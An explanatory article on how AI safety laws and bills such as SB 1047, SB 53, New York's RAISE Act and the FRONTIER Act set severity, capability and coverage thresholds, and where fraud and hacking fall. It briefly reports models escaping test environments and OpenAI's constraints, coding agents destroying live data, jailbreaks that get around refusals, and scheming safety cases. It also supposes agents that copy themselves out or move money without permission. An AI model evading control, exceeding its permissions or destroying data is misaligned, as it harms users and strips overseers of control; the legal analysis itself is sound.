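# Hazardous capability thresholds in AI regulation: from fraud assistance to critical harm

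## What a hazardous capability is and how laws grade it

A hazardous capability is an ability of an AI model that could enable serious harm, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or practical knowledge of how to make a pathogen. Early versions of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, defined the term. Since then, lawmakers in several places have written special rules for the companies that build the most advanced models. These rules cover some dangerous abilities and leave others to the general law on fraud, hacking and negligence.

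One man might ask a chatbot for a telephone script so he can pose as a bank's fraud department and talk a pensioner into moving her savings to a "safe" account. Another might ask it for help, over several weeks, in choosing a virus, growing it and releasing it in a crowded railway station. A well-built chatbot should refuse both, but the phone call would ruin one household, while the virus could kill thousands of people. Lawmakers wrote the special rules with attacks on the scale of the virus release in mind.

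The main reason for the difference is that some harms are too severe to learn about from experience. Phone fraud happens every day and leaves complaints, bank records and occasionally a defendant, so police, banks and AI companies can see what goes wrong and tighten their controls. Nobody wants to learn about engineered pandemics that way. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out this reasoning for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. For most risks they favour "observe and mitigate", which means releasing the technology in stages, monitoring it, and adding stricter measures against the harms that occur. They think this is plainly inadequate for the gravest harms, which call for precaution. Their example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to rule out by calculation, before any test, that a nuclear bomb would ignite the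 atmosphere.

They concede that precaution has drawbacks. Safeguards that developers design before a danger is visible are based on little evidence, so they are more likely to backfire than measures that respond to harm people have already seen. They cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic gains without making flying less safe, as a warning about rules that last longer or reach further than their purpose requires. If they are right, fraud can be a serious harm and still be a poor fit for precautionary rules, because there is already so much evidence about it.

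A second reason is that the harmful use is close to ordinary use. A scam script is a persuasive letter with a lie in it, and a model that could not write one would struggle to write a charity appeal. Biology differs only in degree, though, since the knowledge that helps an attacker also helps a vaccine researcher.

### The basic terms

A model's capability is what a determined person can get it to do, whatever it does by default. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still have the relevant knowledge, and a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the refusal) may reveal it. Shah and colleagues therefore describe testing a model without safeguards to see whether it has the dangerous ability, and adding safeguards only if it does.

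In their definition, misuse occurs when a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Both men in the example above are misusing the chatbot. Misalignment occurs when the system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and it doesn't require a malicious user. Small-scale misuse, such as a single scam or a minor break-in, can be called "ordinary misuse".

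Uplift is the ability that a model gives a person beyond what they could do without it. It depends on the person as much as on the model. An experienced fraudster gains mostly speed from a ready-made script, because he could have written it himself. A beginner who gets expert coaching in virology might gain an ability he could never have developed alone. Regulators worry most about capabilities that provide large uplift and could cause grave harm.

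Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers use it because a developer can count it before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do. The US laws discussed here define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

### Three kinds of threshold

The special rules depend on three lines, and each line measures a different thing.

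- A severity threshold measures harm in the world. It sets how many deaths or injuries, or how much damage, a risk must involve before the special rules apply to it. In California's SB 53 the line is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
- A capability threshold measures the model. It describes a level of ability, for instance being able to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, at which stronger safeguards are due.
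- A coverage threshold measures the developer and its training run, by compute, cost, revenue or spending, and so decides which companies have to comply.

A large developer that trains a model well above the compute threshold has legal duties. The severity threshold determines which risks it must plan for, which include a plague but not a fake bank call. The developer must then judge whether its model makes a plague more likely. Shah and colleagues describe the usual method. The developer works out how an attacker could plausibly cause severe harm, decides what level of ability would make that possible, and ties that level to a score on a set of test tasks. If the model scores below that level, the developer argues that it lacks the capability and needs no further safeguards. If the model scores above it, the developer restricts who can use the model, monitors what they do with it, and protects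 the model's files from theft.

The capability threshold differs from the others because companies mostly write it themselves and the law then refers to what they wrote. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement in the EU and California. A developer can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges it to give the authorities a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish such frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though according to the paper, what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

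Under the US laws, the strongest safeguards apply only to risks that pass all three lines. A small laboratory below the coverage line has none of the special duties, even if its model can provide detailed information about pathogens. A large company whose model writes convincing scam scripts has no extra duties for this ability, because fraud against individual victims fails the severity test before capability is considered.

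### Four steps from scams to mass death

The harms that people worry about run from the everyday to the unprecedented, and it is useful to divide them into four steps.

1. Help with scams. The model writes the fake bank call, and a pensioner loses her savings.
2. Costly cybercrime. A gang uses a model to find a flaw in a company's network and write ransomware, software that locks the company's files until it pays. The loss may run to many millions, but it falls mostly on the firm and its customers.
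3. Attacks on critical infrastructure. An attacker turns the same break-in skills on a power grid, a water system or a hospital network. People who have nothing to do with the target lose services they need, and some may die.
4. Mass-casualty weapons or loss of control. A model helps a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, or a model evades its developers and acts against their intentions.

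*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by reviewers from Arcadia Impact, City St George's and SaferAI, describes two accidents that illustrate the losses in the middle of this range. In 2012 a faulty code release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. A billion-dollar threshold falls between these two losses, which suggests that the damage from a serious cyberattack could be above or below it.

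The steps rank harms, and a single ability can contribute to harms at several steps. Skill at finding software flaws is as useful to a ransomware gang as to someone sabotaging a power grid. It can also contribute to loss of control. Researchers have described a model that breaks out of its environment, earns money through ransomware and rents computers to run copies of itself. A test of hacking skill therefore cannot show by itself which step a model's users will reach.

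The known cases so far are at the low end of the range. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, reviewed the incidents that leading laboratories had disclosed and found none with damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* lists test models that escaped their closed environments to probe outside networks, criminals and spies who used AI tools for autonomous espionage, and coding agents that destroyed live data. These cases are poor evidence about whether models can cause harm at the highest level, because a record without catastrophes is to be expected whether models cannot cause one or can but have not yet done so.

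### Where "severe" begins

People agree on the two ends of the range of harm but disagree about the middle, which Shah and colleagues are unusually open about leaving unsettled. At one end, they write that "any harm that happens regularly is not a severe harm". A fatal self-driving car crash does not count as severe, because human drivers regularly kill people. At the other end are existential risks, which would permanently destroy humanity. They say that what counts as severe between these ends "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" and is a question for society, guided by its tolerance for risk and its idea of harm.

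The rule about regular harms is odd as a measure of size, since road deaths worldwide far exceed the toll of most disasters. It makes more sense as a measure of whether society can learn by observing the harm. But the label can then change with circumstances. If AI made billion-dollar cyberattacks a monthly event, they would stop being "severe" under this definition just as they became intolerable. Shah and colleagues may well not intend this. Their broader description of severe harm, an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, avoids the problem but sets no numerical threshold.

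Outside reviewers examined DeepMind's safety case for the claim that one of its models could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not want. A safety case is a structured argument backed by evidence. The reviewers could not check the claim without knowing what "severe" covered. They argued that until society agrees on an answer, the company has to state the scale of harm it means. In the end, they defined severe harm themselves as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

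DeepMind is not alone in this. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, and all twelve earned less than 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The frameworks often used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. A statute that sets a casualty figure fills that gap for the companies it covers. It also comes about as close as possible to society setting the limit, since legislators chose the number and voters can replace the legislators.

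### Where the idea came from

The vocabulary comes mostly from two 2023 papers, which explain a good deal about the shape of the laws. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities, among them cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. It proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, which is in outline a capability threshold. The list also covers skills that a good scammer uses. Deception includes impersonating a human effectively, and persuasion includes getting people to do things they otherwise would not. Ordinary fraud was left out because of the size of harm the paper had in view, illustrated with tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions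 of dollars. Today's US state laws set the bar at least a hundred times lower, and everyday fraud still falls below it.

Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered whom to regulate. They defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" matters because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone has tested the finished model. Regulators therefore need an early sign of which models to cover, and the paper suggested very large training compute as a first one. The definition excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones such as a drug-discovery program that researchers had set to look for poisons. That program proposed over 40,000 candidate molecules,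 including some known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted rules would suit such programs better.

They admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a statute and that they did not know exactly where "sufficiently dangerous" began. They also wanted other policies alongside frontier rules to address the harms that AI was already causing. The frontier laws exclude fraud because of this division.

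### The laws and bills

Most of the discussion concerns seven texts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, and the narrower SB 53 followed a year later. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, backed the second bill and cited the lessons of the first. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws.

Nothing has passed at the federal level. The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act) has six sponsors from both parties (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One of its two lead authors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to a report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She released an outline on November 19 but no full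 text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Anthropic's draft, the AEGIS Act, has not reached that stage. It became public on October 16, when Politico reported that the company's representatives had been showing it to lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises that report. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a further outline for legislation. The outline includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

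| Law or bill | Place | Date | Status as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California | 2024 | Failed: governor's veto, September 2024 |
| SB 53 | California | Signed September 2025 | Law, in effect since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Signed December 2025, amended 2026 | Law, takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Enacted by October 2026 | Law |
| EU AI Act | European Union | In force since August 2024 | Law; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
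| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | United States | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Pending in House committees; rewrite under way |
| AEGIS Act (Anthropic's draft) | United States | Public since October 16, 2026 | Private draft, not introduced |

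## The severity threshold: how many deaths, how much damage

California reached its current threshold of 50 people or $1 billion after about a year and a half of redrafting. Earlier drafts variously used $500 million, 100 people, or no specific number of people. Some changes to the surrounding wording moved the threshold more than the changes to the figures did.

### SB 1047: "hazardous capability" becomes "critical harm"

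State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The first text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined a hazardous capability as the ability of a covered model (roughly, one above the bill's compute threshold) to be used to enable any of four harms:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties
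- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that autonomously does things that would be crimes if a human did them
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity

The harm also had to be "significantly more difficult to cause" without access to a covered model, which is an uplift test. If a poisoner could get everything he needed from a chemistry textbook, a model's ability to help him would not count as a hazardous capability, however many people he might kill. The test assumed access to no covered model, so a developer could not excuse its model by pointing to a rival's equally capable one.

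The definition also covered abilities that a model showed only after outside experts had retrained or modified it to bring them out. The bill counted removing safeguards as a modification, so a model's refusals did not exclude it from the definition.

This first text also used the term "critical harm," but only as shorthand for the harms on its list. The cyberattack item set its threshold only in dollars, so an attack on a hospital network that killed 300 patients and cost $80 million to repair would have met none of the specific items. A developer or a court could have treated it as a critical harm only under the "comparable severity" clause. The California Legislature's amended text of April 8 kept the definition word for word.

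By June the drafters had closed the gap. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, summarises a version of the bill that defines "critical harm" separately and no longer defines "hazardous capability". The cyberattack and autonomous-crime items now covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

The final bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), passed both houses at the end of August. It kept the four-part structure, including the clause on other grave harms of comparable severity, and applied it to harms that a covered model had "caused or materially enabled". It reduced the uplift condition to an exclusion for harms that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find in public sources other than a covered model.

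When the bill's key term changed from "hazardous capability" to "critical harm", its focus moved from what a model could do to the harm that might result. Under the February text, a developer had to decide before training whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. Under the August text, it had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its tests could take safeguards into account. A model with dangerous knowledge behind strong safeguards would have failed the February standard but might have passed the August one.

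The final text gave no number for "mass casualties", though it specified that the $500 million damage threshold would rise with California's consumer prices every year from 2026, rounded to the nearest $100. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so no court ever had to decide how many casualties the term required.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act: 100 people, then 50

Later texts set a minimum number of casualties. The New York State Senate's 2025 print of the RAISE Act kept the term "critical harm" and defined it as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property. Under its uplift test for harm done by a human attacker, the developer's activities must have made it "substantially easier or more likely" that the attacker could inflict the harm.

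In the summer of 2025, California's SB 53 had almost the same threshold as New York's. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, gives it as more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. New York's "100 or more" set the minimum one person lower.

The July text of SB 53 required the harm to arise from a single incident, scheme or course of conduct involving a "dangerous capability". SB 1047 had used a similar term, "hazardous capability", but limited it to abilities that could lead to mass casualties or $500 million in losses. SB 53's dangerous capabilities had no such limit. They included the ability to assist in a cyberattack of any size, and the figures of 100 people and $1 billion appeared in the separate definition of catastrophic risk. In July Wiener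 agreed to an amendment that would have made developers report the thresholds they used for both dangerous capabilities and catastrophic risk. For a few weeks, then, the bill was on course to require some disclosure about abilities that matter for ordinary misuse.

That ended in September, when the bill's author folded "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", according to a second Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis, written for a September 11 hearing. Developers now have to describe thresholds only for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the law no longer has a term for dangerous capabilities that fall short of that.

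Three other things changed between July and September:

- The number of people fell from more than 100 to more than 50.
- "Scheme, or course of conduct" disappeared, which left the single incident.
- The money test went from damage to "rights in money or property" to damage to, or loss of, "property", and the loss of value of equity (a fall in a company's share price, for instance) no longer counted.

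Lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 widened the law, while the other changes narrowed it. The September analysis describes the amendments as narrowing the law to address opponents' concerns. It lists the share-value rule and the merging of the definitions among them, but not the lower threshold. The overall effect depends on the harm. The enacted law covers an attack that kills 70 people, which the July text did not. The July text probably covered a long campaign of thefts worth $1 billion in total, which the enacted law probably does not.

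In March 2026 New York amended the RAISE Act to adopt California's term, its two figures and its single-incident rule. The table compares the enacted SB 53 with the texts as they stood before that amendment.

| Text | People | Damage | Does serious injury count? | Lost share value | One incident only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 ("hazardous capability") | "Mass casualties" from weapons, no number | At least $500 million | No definition of casualties | No exclusion | No: cyberattacks could be several related incidents |
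| SB 1047, August 2024 ("critical harm") | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million, rising with inflation from 2026 | No definition of casualties | No exclusion | No: one cyberattack or a series |
| RAISE Act, 2025 print ("critical harm") | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Yes | No exclusion | No such rule |
| SB 53, July 2025 ("catastrophic risk") | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Yes | No exclusion | Incident, scheme or course of conduct |
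| SB 53, September 2025, now law ("catastrophic risk") | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | Excluded | Yes |

### Why these numbers

The committees explained why the threshold should be high but not why it should be set at a particular number. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis, *SB 1047*, describes the aim as avoiding the more catastrophic possibilities that experts had warned of. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the same bill by saying that it would prohibit the use of models only in extreme cases. Its July 2025 analysis of SB 53 comes closest to justifying the figures, with one sentence saying that the high threshold means the bill covers "only the most dire situations". These reasons would also fit a threshold of 40 or 400 deaths, or of $300 million or $3 billion in damage. The September analysis repeats most of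 the surrounding passage but omits the sentence about dire situations, and its discussion of scope does not explain why the threshold fell from 100 deaths to 50.

The committee quotes passages on the choice of risks from the report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the expert group Newsom convened after his veto, but these passages contain no derivation of the severity threshold. In them, the group recommends that lawmakers look at marginal risk, meaning whether AI models add to the dangers that society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee applied this to the kinds of harm on SB 53's list. It argued that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can pull the information together and guide that person through making one.

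Marginal risk is a sensible way to choose which kinds of harm to regulate, but it doesn't determine how severe the harm must be. It may even weigh against having a severity threshold. The same committee analysis lists cloned voices in financial scams among the malicious uses of AI, and search engines never offered voice cloning. On marginal risk alone, a scam that uses a cloned voice arguably deserves attention, but it falls outside the law because of the billion-dollar damage threshold.

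The evidence the committee cites about weapons has the same limit. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students got chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, along with protocols for making them and the names of DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. The exercise is relevant to whether chatbots lower the barriers for beginners, but it doesn't help choose between a threshold of 50 victims and one of 100, which would hardly matter in a pandemic anyway. Newsom criticized SB 1047 in his veto message for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities. He wasn't referring to the damage figures, but no published analysis supports the figures in the law he signed a year later either.

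A threshold of 100 people or $1 billion in damage makes one victim equivalent to $10 million of damage for meeting the threshold, which the drafters may not have intended. When California lowered the number of people to 50 and kept the $1 billion figure, the equivalent doubled to $20 million. There may be good reasons to give lives more weight relative to property, but the committee's discussion of scope does not mention that purpose.

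Other laws set much lower loss thresholds. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which commits the US government to share insurers' losses from terrorist attacks, the Treasury Secretary cannot certify an attack as an act of terrorism unless insured property and casualty losses exceed $5 million. The government makes payments only when insured losses across the industry exceed a second threshold, now $200 million in a year. SB 53's figure is 200 times the first amount and five times the second. The difference in how the figures are used helps explain the gap. Officials apply the insurance figures after an attack, to losses that insurers can add up, in order to decide who pays, whereas an AI developer has to apply SB 53's figure in advance, to an attack that will probably never happen. SB 53 also uses a single severity threshold for everything from published safety plans to whistleblower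 protection, while Congress set a low threshold for certifying an attack and a higher one for federal payments.

### Odd results near the line

The threshold of "more than 50" counts deaths and serious injuries equally, so an attack that kills 50 people and injures nobody falls short, while one that seriously injures 51 and kills nobody meets it. The enacted definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, do not specify what makes an injury serious. The committee's own summaries shorten the test to "more than 50 deaths", which omits serious injuries. These probably do the most to broaden the test, because the injured outnumber the dead in most attacks.

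The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed at least a dozen people and left about 50 more severely ill, out of thousands who sought treatment. If severe poisoning counts as a serious injury, a comparable attack would pass SB 53's threshold of 50 but would have missed the earlier threshold of 100. If only deaths counted, it would fall well short of both. The attack is about as clear a case of civilians using a chemical weapon as there has been, yet whether the law would cover one like it depends on details that the committee's analyses hardly discuss.

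An event must also meet either the people test or the money test in full, because the two kinds of harm can't be combined. An attack on a water system that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of equipment would meet neither test, although most people would think it worse than an accident that cost $1.1 billion and hurt nobody.

The money test also depends on which losses count. The enacted law defines property as tangible or intangible, which on an ordinary reading would include shares, but it excludes lost share value. If hackers use a model to break into a listed company, causing $200 million in repairs and stolen funds and a fall in the share price that wipes out $3 billion of market value, only the $200 million counts. The exclusion makes sense because share prices move for many reasons and investors often overreact. It is less clear whether the law counts revenue that a business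 loses while its systems are down, which is a large part of the cost of many cyberattacks. The July wording, "rights in money or property", may have covered this revenue more easily than "damage to, or loss of, property" does. Of the two accidents described earlier, Knight Capital's $460 million trading loss would fall short of every version of the threshold, while CrowdStrike's multibillion-dollar outage might or might not meet it, depending on how much of the disruption counts as a loss of property.

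A foreseeable loss of $900 million falls outside SB 53 only if the developer can be fairly sure that the loss would stay below $1 billion. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm above that threshold, so the worst plausible outcome matters more than the most likely one. If hackers plan to empty a fund that holds $900 million, they can't take more than that, and the case falls outside the law. If they plan to release self-spreading ransomware and the best estimate of the damage is $900 million, there is a good chance that the actual damage would be higher, so a careful developer should treat the case as covered.

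The law does not put a number on "material", which limits the precision that the billion-dollar threshold adds. A threat with a 50% chance of a $900 million loss, and no chance of a larger one, has an expected loss of $450 million. A threat with a 1% chance of a $2 billion loss has an expected loss of $20 million. The law does not cover the first threat, but it may cover the second if a 1% chance is material. A law aimed at disasters too severe to learn from can reasonably put the extreme case ahead of the average, but a developer cannot tell from the text whether 1% is enough.

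### Is a fixed figure a good idea?

The best argument for a number is that developers can't tell what the law covers without one. SB 1047's "mass casualties" could have meant ten people or a thousand, and a developer would have learned which only from a court. The safety frameworks that companies write for themselves also leave terms undefined. A number in a statute is also easy for another state to copy, as New York did.

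A numerical threshold also keeps the law narrow, which matters for getting it passed. Companies know that the duties concern plagues and attacks on power grids, and that a regulator cannot gradually extend them to spam and petty theft. People who fear overreach can accept a special regime for disasters more readily if the law specifies how large a disaster has to be. SB 1047's clause on harms of "comparable severity" offered no such assurance, but it could cover a harm nobody had thought to list, such as a long blackout that destroyed little and killed few but made a region hard to live in. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act kept the clause. Legislators cannot foresee every kind of disaster, so losing it seems to matter more than the choice of any particular number.

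The exact position of any line on a continuous scale is arbitrary, as it is for speed limits and voting ages, so arbitrariness alone is a fairly weak objection. A fairer one is that nobody has shown that the threshold is in roughly the right region, which is a serious problem for cyberattacks. Serious cyberattacks can cost anything from a few million dollars to several billion, so the choice between $500 million and $1 billion determines which attacks a developer has to plan for. The threshold makes almost no difference for a successful engineered pandemic, which would exceed every proposed figure.

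Prediction is the harder problem. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* rejects the claim that SB 1047 would have required developers to guarantee that no possible use of their models could be catastrophic. It agrees with the bill's critics, however, that such certainty is "virtually impossible", partly because it is so difficult to bring out everything a language model can do. A damage figure adds more guesswork, because the developer has to estimate what its model can do, who might misuse it, how far the attack would spread and what it would cost. An error of a factor of two in any of these estimates is enough to move a case across the threshold.

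Employees face the same difficulty with less information. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a "specific and substantial danger" that results from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who thinks a model could help someone kill 30 people has to judge whether it could help kill more than 50, and one who fears a $700 million loss has to judge whether the loss could reach $1 billion. They need only reasonable cause for their belief, and general labour law may also protect them, but estimating casualties is still an awkward requirement for someone deciding whether to risk their job.

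Inflation also lowers the real value of a fixed damage threshold. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lacks the inflation clause that SB 1047 had. After ten years of 3% inflation, a loss of $1 billion would be worth about $740 million in today's money, so the law would gradually cover smaller disasters without being amended. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this duty doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

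## Which conduct counts, and where fraud fits in

SB 53 covers a risk only if the deaths or damage are large enough and come from a model doing something on a short list. Suppose a man uses a chatbot to plan a hotel fire that kills 200 people. The death toll is four times the severity threshold, but SB 53 does not require the chatbot's developer to plan for such a case, because helping an arsonist is not on the list.

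The statute's text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists three kinds of conduct:

- Weapons help. The model gives "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Unsupervised crime. The model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
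- Loss of control. The model evades the control of its developer or its user.

The list's entry for theft includes "theft by false pretense", the traditional legal name for getting someone's property by lying to them. Fraud therefore counts, but only when the model commits it largely unsupervised. Fraud by a person using the model as a tool does not count, however much is stolen, and neither does hacking done that way.

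### Help with weapons

The weapons item is the only one written for a person who does the harm himself with a model's advice. It depends on the term "expert-level", which the statute doesn't define. A chatbot that explains what a nerve agent does to the body offers no more than an encyclopedia does, while one that works out why a particular batch failed does the work of an experienced chemist. The term could mean that the advice is as good as an expert's, or that it lets a beginner work like an expert. Advice could meet the first definition but not the second, because a beginner may be unable to follow it.

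SB 53's list of weapons is also closed. The truck bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 was not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in the ordinary sense, so a model that helped someone build a copy would fall outside SB 53. SB 1047 listed the same four kinds of weapon, but its clause on other grave harms of "comparable severity" could have covered the bomb.

The federal FRONTIER Act, in the bill text that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published, drops "expert-level" and instead requires the model to provide assistance "that is not publicly available". Under this wording, a crude hint that appears in no public source would count, though it might not be expert-level, while patient tutoring from an open textbook would probably not count, even if it were expert-level.

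### Crimes that a model commits on its own

SB 53 doesn't define "meaningful" either. Somebody always starts an agent (a model that carries out a series of actions by itself). If typing the first instruction counted as meaningful intervention, the item would cover little beyond models that act against everyone's wishes, which the loss-of-control item already covers. It makes more sense to judge intervention by what people do while the crime is under way.

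Suppose a man tells an AI agent to raise money for an investment fund that does not exist. If he only checks the bank balance once a month, he is probably not exercising meaningful oversight. If he reads and corrects every email before it goes out, he clearly is. If he clicks "approve" 400 times a day without reading anything, a court could go either way.

The text also doesn't specify whose oversight counts. On a plain reading, a fraudster who supervises his agent provides human oversight, so his case would fall off the list, while the same fraud by an unsupervised agent would stay on it. The developer's monitoring might count as well. If a company's staff review suspicious conversations, its lawyers could argue that the model never acts without human oversight. If that argument succeeded, the item would rarely apply to any model that runs on its developer's own servers. Legislators are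 very unlikely to have intended that, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

The final version of the earlier bill, SB 1047, required only that the model act with "limited" human oversight, intervention or supervision, and SB 53 still used "limited human intervention" in July 2025. Checking an agent once a week is limited oversight but might still be meaningful, so SB 53's enacted wording probably covers fewer cases.

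The list of crimes also shrank. The July draft, as summarised by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, listed extortion, theft and any "serious or violent felony", a category that in California includes arson and kidnapping. The enacted law replaces that category with murder and assault. SB 1047 was broader than both. The California Legislature's final text covered any crime in the state's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if it caused death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss.

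New York started from the same wide position. The New York State Senate's 2025 print of the RAISE Act covered conduct that a model carried out with "limited human intervention" and that would be a Penal Law crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. It had no separate item for hacking and didn't need one, because the Penal Law includes computer crimes. It also covered the many kinds of fraud and forgery that are crimes in New York but are not, strictly speaking, theft. New York amended the Act in March 2026, before it took effect, so no developer has had to apply the wider clause.

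The difference matters most for deaths that nobody intended. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent manage its drug dispensers, and the agent ignores repeated alarms and 120 patients die. A human who did that might be guilty of grossly negligent killing, which is usually manslaughter, not murder. The wording of SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act could have covered this case, while SB 53 covers it only if the conduct amounts to murder or the agent has escaped control.

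For fraud, the hardest part of the test is supposing that a human did what the model did. In theft by false pretense, the thief has to know that a statement is false and intend to cheat the victim, who then hands over property because of it. Language models often make false statements by mistake. If an agent tells investors that a fund holds government bonds when it holds nothing, a human who said the same would be a thief if they knew it was false but not if they believed it. SB 53 does not specify what the imagined human knows or intends. A court could probably infer intent from the pattern of conduct, for instance if the agent sent investors invented balances and made excuses whenever someone asked to withdraw money. But a developer has to make this judgement before any such pattern exists.

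The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave two reasons for the list in September 2025. It wrote that each kind of conduct had required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed, and that models can now work with "minimal or no human prompting", so they could commit crimes or deceive users in ways that earlier technology could not. The argument from expertise fits engineered pathogens and large cyberattacks but not theft, because con artists have never needed specialist training. The argument from autonomy fits theft much better, because an investment fraud that keeps running with nobody in charge of it would be new.

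That also explains why the list leaves out fraud committed by a person using a model, since the model makes the person faster and more convincing but a human is still committing the fraud. The same explanation fits hacking less well. The committee supported its case by describing models that write viruses and other malware and lower the technical barriers for attackers, including those who work for states. In these examples people use a model as a tool, which the enacted list doesn't cover unless the model also carries out the attack largely unsupervised.

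### Evading control

The loss-of-control item requires no weapon and no crime. Suppose an agent copied itself out of its developer's servers, took over other computers to keep running, and in doing so shut down an ambulance service. The item would apply if the shutdown killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, and nobody would have to decide what the agent intended or what crime a human would have committed.

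A recent case fits this item but falls far short of the severity threshold. In July 2026 a model escaped OpenAI's constraints and did things that the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) compares to a human committing a string of white-collar felonies. The escape counts as loss of control, and the model's other acts might count as unsupervised crime, depending on what they were. Under SB 53, a similar escape would matter as evidence about what a worse one could do.

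The word "evading" could be read to cover conduct that the other items on the list exclude. Most people who use a chatbot for fraud or hacking have to get around its refusals first, often with a jailbreak. When that works, the model does something its developer tried to prevent, and a prosecutor could argue that it has evaded the developer's control. That reading would put human-run fraud back on the list, along with truck bombs and everything else the other two items leave out. The argument is weak, because the statute covers a model that evades control, whereas in a jailbreak the user does the evading, and because it would make the limits in the other items pointless. Still, the law does not define "control" in a way that would settle the question.

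An agent can also evade its user's control while working for a criminal. If a fraudster orders his agent to ask permission before each transfer and it starts moving money without asking, it has evaded his control, and the case would probably be on the list.

### Hacking with a human in charge

Hacking by a person who uses a model for help has moved on and off the list of covered conduct more often than any other kind of conduct. The final version of SB 1047 covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure whether a model carried them out itself or gave a person "precise instructions" for them.

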